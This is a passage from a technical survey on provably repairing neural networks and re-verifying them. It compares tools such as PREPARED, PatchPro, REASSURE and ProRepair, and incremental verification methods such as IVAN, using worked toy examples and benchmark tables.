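Suppose a new weight w multiplies an input that lies between l and u. The product is largest at one end of the interval, but which end depends on the sign of w. PREPARED covers both cases by requiring the product's upper limit to be at least l·w and at least u·w. Both conditions are linear in w, and together they describe the maximum exactly. The lower limit must in turn be at most l·w and at most u·w. For the rest of the network, the rules are:

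- A ReLU's upper limit must be at least 0 and at least the upper limit of its input, which is also exact.
- A ReLU's lower limit is the lower limit of its input multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. This is valid but can be loose.
- In layers after the first edited one, the weights stay fixed and only the biases may change, because the limits coming in are themselves variables and would multiply the weights.

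The program then minimises the parameter change, subject to the property holding for the worst combination of output limits. Layers before the first edited one need no variables because an ordinary verifier such as DeepPoly bounds their outputs once. The size of the program therefore depends only on the layers that may change. The number of inputs in the ball no longer matters much, and the repair can cover a full ℓ∞ ball around an image.

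### The price of a relaxation

As in certified training, loose bounds can force a larger change than necessary. Suppose only class A's constant score may change in the small network at ε = 0.6. The exact condition requires a rise of 0.2. The triangle relaxation bounds B's score by 1.8, so the constant must rise by 0.8. PREPARED passes only separate bounds from layer to layer, so its bound on B's score is 2.4 and the constant must rise by 1.4.

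If the two output weights can also change, the smallest ℓ∞ change is 0.41, compared with 0.09 under the exact condition. As with interval training, the repaired network is robust up to twice the specified radius.

Looseness can also cause PREPARED to miss a repair. Suppose the specification adds that (1, 0) must stay in class B, and only the output layer may change. Raising A's constant to 1.2 meets both requirements, because B scores 2 at (1, 0). But PREPARED's program requires a to be at least 1.2 times w1 + w2 for the square, and less than w1 + w2 for the added point. No non-negative weights satisfy both conditions, and negative ones don't help, so the program has no solution. Like APRNN, PREPARED can therefore guarantee the repairs it finds but cannot prove that a layer cannot be repaired.

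### PREPARED on competition properties

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. No earlier tool solved the general problem efficiently, so they built two counterexample loops as baselines. Both searched for violations with DL2 and called α,β-CROWN when the search found none. One loop used DL2's training to change the weights, and the other used APRNN.

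| Task | Time limit | PREPARED | DL2 loop | APRNN loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one violated property | 10 minutes | 423 of 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Satisfy all of a network's properties | 1 hour | 62 of 66 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED finished each single-property repair within 45 seconds. The ten-minute limit probably accounts for some of its lead over the loops. On ACAS Xu, the loops repaired at most 5 of 47 single properties in that time, but with an hour and larger training batches, they made 38 and 40 of 42 networks satisfy all their properties.

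The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show whether the repaired networks were still useful. This matters because PREPARED could change each parameter by up to 10 in either direction.

### Balls around images and sentences

Tao and Thakur measured accuracy when they repaired local robustness. They started with seven-layer convolutional networks trained with SABR. For each network, they took 50 foggy images that it misclassified and centred an ℓ∞ ball on each image, with radius 0.5/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. The loops here use DL2, SABR or STAPS, another certified training method, and stop when a verifier has proved the network robust on all 50 balls. The accuracy columns give the percentage of ordinary test images classified correctly, then the certified accuracy.

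| Method | CIFAR-10, balls proved | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, time (s) | TinyImageNet, balls proved | TinyImageNet, accuracy | TinyImageNet, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 | 79.24 / 75.77 | | 0 | 28.85 / 20.46 | |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25 / 71.45 | 88 | 50 | 28.16 / 16.80 | 663 |
| DL2 loop | 50 | 73.59 / 70.42 | 4,780 | 47 | 22.83 / 15.06 | 14,400 |
| SABR loop | 50 | 57.10 / 52.72 | 38 | 50 | 20.24 / 13.38 | 230 |
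| STAPS loop | 50 | 57.38 / 54.26 | 15 | 50 | 20.84 / 13.14 | 112 |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96 / 75.14 | 20 | 12 | 28.75 / 18.61 | 417 |

Among the methods that repaired all 50 balls, PREPARED kept the most accuracy, but correcting 50 images still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four percentage points. PREPARED also generalised less than the loops. Of 200 versions of the TinyImageNet images with other amounts of corruption, its network classified 149 correctly, compared with 190 to 192 for the networks from the loops. APRNN preserved accuracy best but left most balls unproved because it cannot enumerate their corners.

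The reported PREPARED repairs of both image networks changed only the last layer. The method can change more than one layer, but these results are not evidence that doing so helps.

They also repaired a 12-layer BERT transformer that classifies sentences by sentiment. A word cannot change by 0.0001, so an ℓ∞ ball around a sentence only makes sense for its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the network. A proof then covers small changes to these numbers. It covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies in the ball, which is unlikely at such small radii.

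At radius 0.0001, the verifier DeepT could handle 66 sentences and had proved 60 of them robust before repair. PREPARED raised that number to 66, while accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. At radius 0.0005, DeepT could handle 26 sentences, and PREPARED raised the number proved robust from 24 or 25 (the paper's text and table differ) to 26. The DL2 loop and APRNN each left some sentences unproved at both radii. The task was small, with at most eight balls to repair across both radii. DeepT is also incomplete, so the network may already have been robust on some of these balls.

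### Thousands of images in a vision transformer

When the specification lists only points, a linear program can repair the last layer of almost any classifier, whatever the earlier layers contain, but the program can be very large. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it has an unknown for every weight of every class and 999 comparisons for each listed image. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur present a tool, PRoViT, that shrinks the program by changing only the weights of classes that appear in the repair list. The new score of an image's correct class must then exceed the new scores of the other listed classes and the highest score that the original network gave any class. The second condition covers the remaining classes, because their scores don't change.

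With 2,000 images from four classes, the number of unknowns falls by a factor of 250, and the number of comparisons falls from about two million to 8,000. On one transformer, the full program took 28,115 seconds for 700 images, while the reduced program took 261 seconds. The full program ran out of memory with more than 700 images.

Nawas and colleagues tested PRoViT on ImageNet photographs with added fog, frost, snow or brightness, using networks that initially classified about a fifth of them correctly. The table gives results for the transformer ViT-L/32, which was 77% accurate on ordinary images. Each cell gives drawdown, then the gain on similar images, in percentage points.

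| Method | 2,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 76.80 / 24.70 | timed out |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.22 / 53.40 | 3.24 / 36.20 |
| Linear program | 0.01 / 43.82 | 0.02 / 31.69 |
| One round of fine-tuning, then the program | 0.08 / 49.07 | 0.74 / 37.76 |

Every method that finished, including plain fine-tuning, corrected all the listed images. For finitely many points, running the network is enough to check the result, so the guarantee doesn't require a linear program. The benefit of using one here is the very low drawdown. Fine-tuning all layers destroyed almost all of the network's ordinary accuracy, perhaps partly because of poor settings. The lists also have little variety for their length, since the 500 images for each class are altered versions of only five photographs.

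The approach worked less well on convolutional networks. For 2,000 images, the linear program alone had a drawdown of 11.28 points on ResNet152 and 1.03 on VGG19, while fine-tuning the last layer had drawdowns of 78 and 56 points. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work.

### Constraints on gradients

In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) extend the approach from outputs to gradients, which describe how the output changes as the input changes. Their tool, ProGrad, takes a list of inputs with linear constraints on the gradient at each, and uses a linear program to find a small parameter change that satisfies them all. They applied it to gradient-based explanations of predictions by image classifiers and by the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They also used it to train networks under gradient constraints that stand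 in for safety limits in control systems and for physical laws.

A constraint of this kind limits the slope only at the listed inputs, so it does not guarantee robustness in a ball around them. At (0.6, 0.05) in the small network, the slope of class B's score in x1 is w1 + w2. If the two weights end up equal, requiring this slope to be at most 5/3 corrects that input, because B's score there is 0.6·(w1 + w2) + 0.05·(w1 − w2), which is then at most 1. But w1 = 2/3 and w2 = 1 also satisfy the constraint, and with those weights class B still has the higher score at (0.6, −0.6), 1.2 to 1.

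## Adding patches and correcting early layers

The methods in the previous section all change weights that the network uses for every input. REASSURE and PatchPro instead add a patch, which leaves those weights unchanged and corrects the output in a chosen part of the input space. ProRepair, a tool from 2025, changes weights rather than adding a patch, but does so in the early layers.

### A patch for one linear region

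*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, which repairs a ReLU network one linear region at a time. REASSURE identifies the linear region containing a faulty input by checking which units are active at that input. A linear program then finds an affine correction p(x) that gives the right class throughout the region while keeping the largest change as small as possible.

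To confine the correction to the region, REASSURE builds a support network. Write each border as a condition tᵢ(x) ≥ 0. The function

s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt)

equals 1 when t ≥ 0 and 0 when t ≤ −1/γ, so a larger γ makes it fall more steeply. For a region with k borders, the support network is

g(x) = ReLU(s(t1) + … + s(tk) − k + 1),

which equals 1 inside the region and fades to 0 outside it. The patch adds

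ReLU(p(x) − K(1 − g(x))) − ReLU(−p(x) − K(1 − g(x)))

to the output, where K is at least as large as the size of p(x) anywhere in the input domain. Where g = 1, this equals p(x). Where g = 0, both ReLUs are off and the output doesn't change.

In the small network at ε = 0.6, class B wins by 1.1 to 1 at the faulty input (0.5, 0.6). The first hidden unit is on and the second is off, so the borders are x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x2 − x1 ≥ 0. Adding the top edge of the square, 0.6 − x2 ≥ 0, keeps the patch inside the ball. The region is the top triangle, where class B's score is x1 + x2. This score is highest at (0.6, 0.6), where it is 1.2, so the correction has to lower it by 0.2 there. One solution is p(x) = −(x1 + x2)/6, which lowers B's score at the faulty input to 0.92. With γ = 10, the patch is off at (0.3, 0.8), so that point stays in class B. No edit to the output layer could correct the faulty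 input and also keep this point in class B.

The ball still contains counterexamples, because three of its four linear regions had violations:

| Triangle | Score of class B | Where class B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Top | x1 + x2 | near (0.6, 0.6) |
| Right | 2·x1 | wherever x1 > 0.5 |
| Bottom | x1 − x2 | near (0.6, −0.6) |
| Left | 0 | nowhere |

At (0.6, 0), class B still wins, 1.2 to 1, so the smallest margin in the square is −0.2, as before. Two more patches, −x1/3 for the right triangle and −(x1 − x2)/6 for the bottom one, complete the repair. Inside the square, the three patches have the same effect as lowering both output weights to 5/6. Outside it, the network changes only in a thin strip along the border.

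### The guarantees and their conditions

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE is sound and complete. Sound here means that the patched network is correct on the whole linear region, including at undiscovered faulty inputs. Complete means that REASSURE can find a patch for any faulty input. Such a patch always exists because the network is affine on the region, so an affine correction can turn it into any other affine function, even a constant one that gives the right class the highest score. For a set of inputs, the guarantee holds only if the set is made up of whole linear regions.

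The parameter γ controls how far the patches' effect extends beyond the patched regions. For any positive distance, a large enough γ leaves the output unchanged at every input farther than that distance from the regions.

These results don't make REASSURE practical for repairing a ball around an image, since such a ball can cross an enormous number of linear regions. Fu's dissertation, *Neural network editing* (2024), also describes a later method that returns to changing weights, this time to repair global robustness. Every counterexample to global robustness must come with a large gradient, so the method looks for large gradients to find the regions that need repair. It then computes the smallest weight change that provably repairs those regions.

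### A patch for a whole ball

PatchPro avoids listing linear regions by giving each ball one patch. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a repaired network with three parts:

- the original network, unchanged;
- a patch module for each listed ball, which is a small network, usually with a single linear layer;
- an indicator that checks which listed balls contain the input and adds the outputs of their patches to the original scores.

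PatchPro trains each patch with a loss computed from DeepPoly's linear bounds on the sum of the original network and the patch. As in ART, the loss is zero only if the bounds prove the property. If training stalls, PatchPro splits the ball into smaller boxes and continues.

For the small network at ε = 0.6, the linear bound on the margin is −0.2 − x1. A patch that adds x1 + 0.2 to class A's score raises this bound to zero throughout the square, so a single linear layer repairs all three faulty triangles. At the right-hand edge, the patch raises A's score by 0.8, although 0.2 would be enough. In certified training, such an excess made the network robust over twice the intended radius. Here the patch is off outside the square, so the excess has no effect there.

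PatchPro trains each ball's patch separately, and the proof for a ball covers the original network plus that ball's own patch. Where two listed balls overlap, the indicator adds both patches. Neither proof covers the network with both patches, so overlapping balls need a further check.

Chi and colleagues compared PatchPro with other tools on MNIST. These are the results for a convolutional network and 100 balls of radius 0.1. TRADES is an adversarial training method. The fourth column gives the share of balls in which AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, failed after the repair.

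| Tool | Listed adversarial inputs corrected (%) | Drawdown (points) | Listed balls that withstood attacks (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |
| APRNN | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 105 |
| REASSURE | 100 | 0.0 | 0 | 897 |
| TRADES | 94 | 0.7 | 57 | 10 |
| ART | 10 | 88.7 | 11 | 1,023 |
| PatchPro | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 30 |

REASSURE corrected every listed input without lowering accuracy, but the attacks found another adversarial input in every ball. PatchPro scored 100% in both columns with zero drawdown on all three MNIST networks, for up to 1,000 balls and radii up to 0.3.

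The indicator already identifies which ball the input is in, and each ball has a known class, so a rule that returned class A for every input in the square would give the same guarantee without any training or bounds. In a test on CIFAR-10, Chi and colleagues replaced the separate patches with a single one, and it corrected only 8% to 18% of the listed inputs. Most of PatchPro's success on the listed balls therefore seems to come from the indicator. The patches would be more useful than a list of exceptions only if they also helped with unlisted inputs.

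### What PatchPro does for other inputs

PatchPro also applies its patches to inputs outside all the listed balls, but this step is a heuristic with no proof. For each such input, it adds every patch trained for the class that the original network predicts. It uses the same patches for the whole ball around that input.

With this heuristic, accuracy under AutoAttack was between 91.3% and 98.3% on MNIST test images. On CIFAR-10, a VGG19 network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.4% at perturbation sizes of both 4/255 and 8/255, the same as on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network in CTBench had less than half that accuracy at 8/255.

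The likely reason is that the test gives PatchPro the unaltered image first, and PatchPro keeps the patches it selects for that image during the attack. In use, an attacker may send only the altered image. Suppose the small network has the patch for A from above and the new input is (0.3, 0.65), just outside the square. The original network predicts A, with a score of 1 against 0.95 for B, so PatchPro adds the patch. If an attacker then moves the input to (0.4, 0.7), the attack fails because A still scores higher, 1.6 to 1.1. But if (0.4, 0.7) arrives first, the original network predicts B, PatchPro adds no patch, and the attack succeeds. If the list also had a patch for B, PatchPro would add it and reinforce the wrong answer.

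Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic may choose the wrong patches when the original network misclassifies the input. They suggest a separate detector to recognise adversarial inputs and recover their class. Achieving the measured rates therefore depends on either such a detector, which the experiments did not include, or seeing a clean version of each image beforehand.

On large networks, PatchPro also loses its guarantee for the listed balls. DeepPoly's bounds become too loose over many layers, so PatchPro starts its analysis at a late layer. It estimates the values that can occur there by running attacks in the ball and drawing a box around the results. Other inputs in the ball can produce values outside this box, and Chi and colleagues state that this version has no provable guarantee. All their results for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet come from this version, although the abstract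 claims provable repair in 100% of cases on several high-dimensional datasets. Only the MNIST and ACAS Xu results have a proof.

### Correcting the features instead

ProRepair, the tool by Ma and colleagues, repairs a network without adding anything to it. It divides the layers into an early part, which computes features, and a late part, which turns features into scores. It keeps the late part fixed and trains the early part to produce features that the late part already classifies correctly.

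To correct one input, ProRepair first looks for a box of features that the late part of the network classifies correctly. It starts with a small box around the input's current features and uses linear bounds to check the whole box. If the check fails, it moves the box's centre to the corner where the bounds are best and tries again. Once it has found a correct box, it trains the early layers to bring the features closer to the box's centre. If their distance from the centre is at most the box's radius, the features are inside the box, so the classification must be right.

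In the small network, let the features be the two weighted sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, before the ReLUs. At (0.6, 0.6) they are (1.2, 0). With a radius of 0.1, the search goes like this:

| Centre of the box | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | −0.4 |
| (1.1, −0.1) | −0.2 |
| (1.0, −0.1) | −0.1 |
| (0.9, −0.1) | 0 |

The target is therefore (0.9, −0.1). Gradient descent on the distance lowers all four weights of the first layer, and training can stop as soon as the network's output for the input is correct. At that point, the first weighted sum is 0.833·(x1 + x2).

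To repair a whole region, ProRepair repeats this correction on successive counterexamples. It uses linear bounds on the full network to estimate the worst input, corrects the network's output for that input, and then tries to verify the region. If the proof fails, it splits the region in two along the input feature with the largest product of range width and estimated effect on the output. In the example, (0.6, −0.6) is still a counterexample after the first correction, and x1 has the larger effect, so ProRepair splits the square at x1 = 0 and continues with both halves. The loop may fail, but any repair it returns is sound because ProRepair returns a network only when the verifier has proved every piece.

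Ma and colleagues chose the early layers because changing late ones can cause many previously correct features to be misclassified. In one of their examples, an APRNN repair lowered accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for ProRepair. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that repairing later layers generally caused less drawdown with their linear-programming method. The methods also choose the new weights differently, so neither result isolates the effect of the layer.

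### ProRepair's results on single inputs

Ma and colleagues ran all the comparisons below themselves. For pointwise repair, they corrected 100 corrupted digits at a time, for each of 15 kinds of corruption. These are averages for a network with six layers of 100 units, where the third column covers other images with the same corruption:

| Tool | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on similar images (%) | Time (s) |
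|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.29 | 75.26 | |
| ProRepair | 95.60 | 88.08 | 1.6 |
| PRDNN | 93.76 | 76.71 | 5.1 |
| APRNN | 93.44 | 80.25 | 99.8 |
| REASSURE | 96.29 | 75.39 | 1,921.1 |

REASSURE kept the network's accuracy but hardly generalised, and Ma and colleagues compare it to a look-up table. Across all the networks in this experiment, ProRepair was faster than the other provable methods, ranging from 5 times faster than PRDNN to 2,000 times faster than REASSURE.

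ProRepair also repaired networks with backdoors, which an attacker had trained to misclassify any image containing a hidden trigger. After repair using 50 images with the trigger, the networks correctly classified about 70% of other such images, on average, and lost less than two percentage points of clean accuracy. The largest loss in the main experiment was about five points, on CIFAR-100. The method also worked on networks with smooth activation functions (tanh or GELU).

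### ProRepair's results on regions

One safety property of ACAS Xu requires "clear of conflict" to be the preferred advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. For this property, ProRepair repaired all 36 networks that Ma and colleagues tested, in at most 21 seconds each, whereas APRNN repaired eight. Choosing cuts by the width of the range alone repaired 34 networks and took more than twice as many steps.

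APRNN was the best earlier method in this test only because the test included no others. Chi and colleagues had reported that ART and PatchPro each repaired 35 of the same 36 networks. They also found that, on other inputs, networks repaired with ART gave different answers from the originals 5.2% of the time, while those repaired with PatchPro never did. Ma and colleagues did not measure such changes for ACAS Xu because its training and test data are not public.

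For adversarial perturbations, each task was to make a network robust on one region in which only the first k non-zero pixels could change. On MNIST, with 16 pixels and a radius of 0.1, ProRepair completed all 20 tasks in under a second each. APRNN took hours, completed 18, and in the worst case lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with 10 pixels and a radius of 2/255, ProRepair completed all 20 tasks and APRNN completed none.

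ProRepair can handle more inputs than this, but its success then depends on the verifier. The table gives the number of CIFAR-10 tasks it completed out of 50:

| Bounds used | 20 inputs | 60 inputs | 100 inputs | 160 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 49 | 39 | 11 | 0 |
| Forward linear bounds | 50 | 48 | 48 | 34 |
| auto_LiRPA's tightest bounds | 50 | 49 | 48 | 41 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so even the tasks in the last column leave 95% of them fixed. Ma and colleagues also let all 784 pixels of a digit change, and ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 tasks, but the radius was 0.001, a hundred times smaller than in the 16-pixel tasks. They didn't compare ProRepair with PREPARED, which had already repaired full balls around CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5/255. These results therefore don't show which tool is better for ordinary local robustness.

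### What the repaired networks cost to run and verify

ProRepair returns a network of the same size, which takes the same time to run and works with the same verifiers. A REASSURE patch needs two ReLUs for every border of its region. The patch for the top triangle has nine ReLUs, more than four times as many as the network it repairs. In a digit classifier with 600 hidden units, a region can have up to 600 borders with 784 weights each, so a single patch can need about 470,000 weights, while the whole original network has about 130,000. PatchPro's linear patches are smaller, with 7,850 parameters each for MNIST, but each ball needs its own, and the indicator has to compare each new input with every listed centre.

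The patched networks are also harder to verify. REASSURE's output is still a ReLU network, so existing tools can process it, but the steep slopes at the borders make fast bounds very loose. With γ = 1,000, the triangle relaxation of ReLU(γt + 1) for the border x2 = x1 can be wrong by about 600 over the square, although the step function that this ReLU helps to compute never exceeds 1. PatchPro's indicator is an "if" statement, and the scores jump where it switches. If a ball lies partly inside a listed ball, a verifier has to treat the parts inside and outside separately.

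At (0.6, 0), on the right-hand edge of the square, A wins by 1.8 to 1.2 after the PatchPro repair. Just outside the square, the patch is off and B wins by 1.2 to 1. Rounding can move an input across this border. In single precision, 0.6 becomes about 0.60000002. An indicator that compares this value with a double-precision 0.6 places the point outside the square and switches the patch off, so the proved property fails in the deployed program. Proving the patch on a slightly larger square, and switching it on throughout that square, prevents this.

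Patches keep most earlier proofs valid, because the network's output is unchanged on any ball that doesn't touch a patched region or the strip where a patch fades. With PatchPro, this holds only if the heuristic for other inputs is switched off. ProRepair doesn't guarantee this, because changing the early layers can affect the output for any input. In the example, its first correction lowers class B's score at (0.3, 0.8) from 1.1 to 0.92, which moves that point to class A.

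## Testing and re-verifying the repaired network

A provable repair guarantees that the network assigns the right class to every input in the listed balls. This guarantee doesn't show how the repair affected the network's behaviour outside them, and it applies only to the weights that the repair tool computed, which may still change before deployment.

### The acceptance procedure

Before a repaired network replaces the original, someone should run these checks in order:

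1. Export the network in the form that will run, and verify every listed ball with a tool that shares no bounding code with the repair tool. An "unknown" verdict counts as a failure.
2. Re-verify every property that a verifier had proved for the original network.
3. Measure accuracy on data that played no part in the repair, including the choice of settings and the decision to stop.
4. Attack the balls held out of the specification, then verify those in which the attack fails.
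5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 after quantisation, pruning, further training or any other change to the weights.

The first step matters even for a repair that comes with a proof. A bug in a shared library, like the average-pooling one described earlier, could affect both the repair and its proof. Linear programming solvers also accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶, so a computed repair can fall just short of the exact solution.

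Suppose we repair the small network at ε = 0.6 by lowering both output weights from 1 to 0.825. The smallest margin in the square is now 0.01, so the repair passes step 1. For step 2, take the ball of radius 0.35 around (1, 0), where the original network classified every point as B with a margin of at least 0.3. The repaired network still classifies every point there as B, but the smallest margin is now about 0.07.

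In step 3, finding no new errors on a small test set is only weak evidence that the repair caused none. If the network's output goes from right to wrong on none of 1,000 test inputs, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Step 4 also requires the same measurement on the original network, for comparison. Before the repair, the balls of radius 0.6 around (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0) both contained violations. After it, the smallest margin is 0.09 in the first ball and −0.16 in the second, so the repair has generalised only to the first.

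### Why the smallest edit is fragile

In a minimal repair, the smallest margin in at least one listed ball is exactly 0, or exactly τ if the specification requires a margin of τ. If the smallest margin were above this value in every ball, we could move all the weights slightly back towards their original values, and the property would still hold with a smaller edit.

For the small network, the minimal repair sets both output weights to 5/6, or 0.8333…, which no binary format can store exactly. Rounding down to 0.833 leaves a margin of 0.0004, but rounding up to 0.834 gives a margin of −0.0008 at (0.6, 0.6), so the property fails. If quantisation allows only multiples of 1/128, the nearest value is 107/128, which gives a margin of about −0.003.

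Requiring a positive margin τ prevents this. Each weight can then be at most (1 − τ)/1.2, so each must change by 1/6 + τ/1.2. If rounding moves both weights by up to e, the margin falls by at most 1.2e. A margin of 0.01 therefore allows errors of up to 0.0083 per weight, which covers rounding to two decimals or to multiples of 1/128.

The price is a larger edit. In this table, the fourth column covers inputs outside the repaired square whose features both lie between −1 and 1:

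| Required margin τ | New weights | Change to each weight | Inputs outside the square that move from B to A | Smallest lead of B in the ball around (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 6.3% | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 6.9% | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 13.4% | −0.025 |

With τ = 0.1, the repair breaks a property that the original network satisfied, although the two balls don't overlap. If both weights stay equal, this happens for any τ above about 0.077. Basing τ on the precision of the deployed format is therefore better than making it as large as possible. A deep network has no simple formula for the effect of rounding, so the practical approach is to quantise the repaired network, verify it, and repeat the repair with a larger τ if the proof fails.

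Repairs based on loose bounds are fragile in a different way, because rounding can break the proof even when the property still holds. Interval bounds prove the property only once both weights are down to 0.4167, where the true margin is 0.5. Rounding the weights up to 0.417 lowers the interval bound to −0.0008, so a verifier that used only intervals would return "unknown". A verifier with tighter bounds would still prove the property.

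### Reusing the tree of cases

Steps 2 and 5 can require hundreds of verification runs on a network that has hardly changed. Incremental verification is meant to shorten these runs by reusing work from earlier ones.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which keeps the tree of cases from a branch-and-bound proof. Each split has an "on" and an "off" side, so the final cases cover every input in the ball whatever the weights are. IVAN computes new bounds for these cases on the changed network and splits further where a bound fails. It reuses only the list of cases from the old proof, so the new proof is sound.

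At ε = 0.4, the branch-and-bound proof for the original small network needed five bounds and ended with three cases. Suppose further training raises both output weights from 1 to 1.05. A fresh run would again compute five bounds, but starting from the three final cases would require only three bounds, each equal to 0.16.

The old tree can also be larger than necessary. After the repair to 0.825, the bound on the whole square is 0.01, which proves the property, so checking the old tree's three cases takes two more bounds than necessary. IVAN removes splits that did little to improve the bound in the first run. Here it would remove the first split, leaving two cases. It also reorders any new splits to favour the ReLUs that improved the bound most in the first run.

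For changes to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues prove how large an edit the old tree can tolerate. The tree still gives the same answer if the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is at most

|b| / (‖c‖₂ · η).

Here b is the lowest bound among the final cases, c is the list of coefficients that turns the scores into the margin, and η is the largest ℓ2 norm that the relaxation allows for the values entering the last layer. In the small network, c = (1, −1), and at ε = 0.4, b = 0.2 and η = 0.8, so the limit is about 0.18. Raising both weights by 0.05 is a change of about 0.07, which is well below the limit.

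A minimal repair has b = 0 at best, so this theorem guarantees no tolerance. With τ = 0.01 at ε = 0.6, the limit is about 0.0059. Rounding the two output weights to multiples of 1/128 is a change of at most 0.0055, so the old tree will still work for the quantised network.

IVAN's speed-up depends on how much the weights change. The table shows how many times faster it was than starting from scratch. The random changes apply to every weight in the network:

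| Network | 16-bit quantisation | 8-bit quantisation | Random changes of 2% | Random changes of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

IVAN's geometric mean speedup was 2.4x for the quantised image classifiers and 3.8x for ACAS Xu. Most of the time saved was on hard queries. In the best case, pruning reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28, which cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. With random changes of 10%, the old splits were usually ineffective, and IVAN was slower than a fresh run on four of the five networks.

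These experiments didn't include repaired networks, although Ugare and colleagues name repair as a use for the method. A repair can change a few weights a lot rather than all of them slightly. For image classifiers, the baseline was a verifier that solves linear programs on CPUs, so the gain over a tool such as α,β-CROWN may be smaller. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) treats combining incremental methods with techniques designed for verifying a network from scratch as an open question.

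Bosman and colleagues tested a similar idea inside an integer-programming solver. They point out that changing the weights leaves the search tree usable but may invalidate the old bounds and cutting planes. In 133 queries where the stored run came from a different MNIST network, the average time fell from 978 to 350 seconds, mostly because of queries that had previously timed out, but 43 became slower. The networks were trained separately rather than edited from one another, so this was a harder test than a small repair would be.

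### Why learned conflicts do not carry over

The conflicts that Marabou learns depend on the network's weights, so they may no longer hold after an edit. In the small network at ε = 0.4, a verifier can learn three conflicts: no counterexample has the first unit off, none has the second unit off, and none has both on. Together these rule out every case, so a verifier that kept them after an edit would return "proved" without checking the new weights. If the edit had raised the second output weight to 1.3, that verdict would be false, because class B would win by 1.04 to 1 at (0.4, −0.4).

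Elsaleh and colleagues define refinement in a way that rules out this error. One query refines another if both concern the same network and if its input region and set of forbidden outputs are each contained in the other's. Shrinking the ball satisfies all three conditions. Changing the weights violates the first, even if the ball and the classes stay the same.

Refinement is sufficient but not necessary for reusing old conflicts. Lowering both output weights to 0.825 does not change the first layer, so each input activates the same units as before, and it never raises class B's score. All the old conflicts therefore remain valid for this repair. An edit to an earlier layer, or one that raises some weights and lowers others, would need a different argument.

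Otherwise, the verifier can check each old conflict again before using it. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this for quantised and pruned networks. It first reduces each conflict to a minimal set of unit states that still rules out a counterexample, then tests whether that set also rules one out in the compressed network. Shorter conflicts are quicker to test and exclude more cases.

Queries about the repaired network can safely share conflicts learned on that same network. This helps if step 4 includes finding the largest robust radius around each held-out input. On an MNIST network, Elsaleh and colleagues reduced the average time for such a search from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The search finished within the time limit for 185 of 1,000 inputs, up from 160. The 1.92-fold speed-up mentioned earlier came from splitting the input region of control problems.

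### Proof templates and their limits

A verifier can also reuse a result from the middle of the network. A proof template is a set of values at one layer, usually a box, that the verifier has proved the remaining layers always classify correctly. If the bounds for a new query fall inside the template at that layer, the verifier can stop there. In the original small network, class A wins or ties whenever both hidden units are between 0 and 0.5. Both units stay in that range for every input in the ball of radius 0.4 around (−0.3, 0), so the verifier can use the template to prove that class A wins or ties throughout the ball, without any calculation in the output layer.

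*Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates for repeated queries on one network. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, extended these templates to quantised and pruned versions of a network and reported speed-ups of up to 4.1 times with the verifier DeepZ. Their method handles patches, rotation, brightening and changes to a few pixels, and works only with incomplete verifiers.

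A template depends on the weights after its layer. ProRepair edits early layers, so templates in the unchanged later layers remain valid. PREPARED edited the last layer in its image experiments. Such an edit affects every template, so the verifier has to prove each one again.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines when templates save time on a single network. A template for many queries must treat a unit as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. When the queries make different units unstable, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Queries match templates more often in later layers, but a match there leaves less work to skip. In a seven-layer network whose layers all take equally long to verify, a template after layer 3 that matches 80% of queries can speed up verification by a factor of at most 1.84, even if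 creating and checking the template takes no time.

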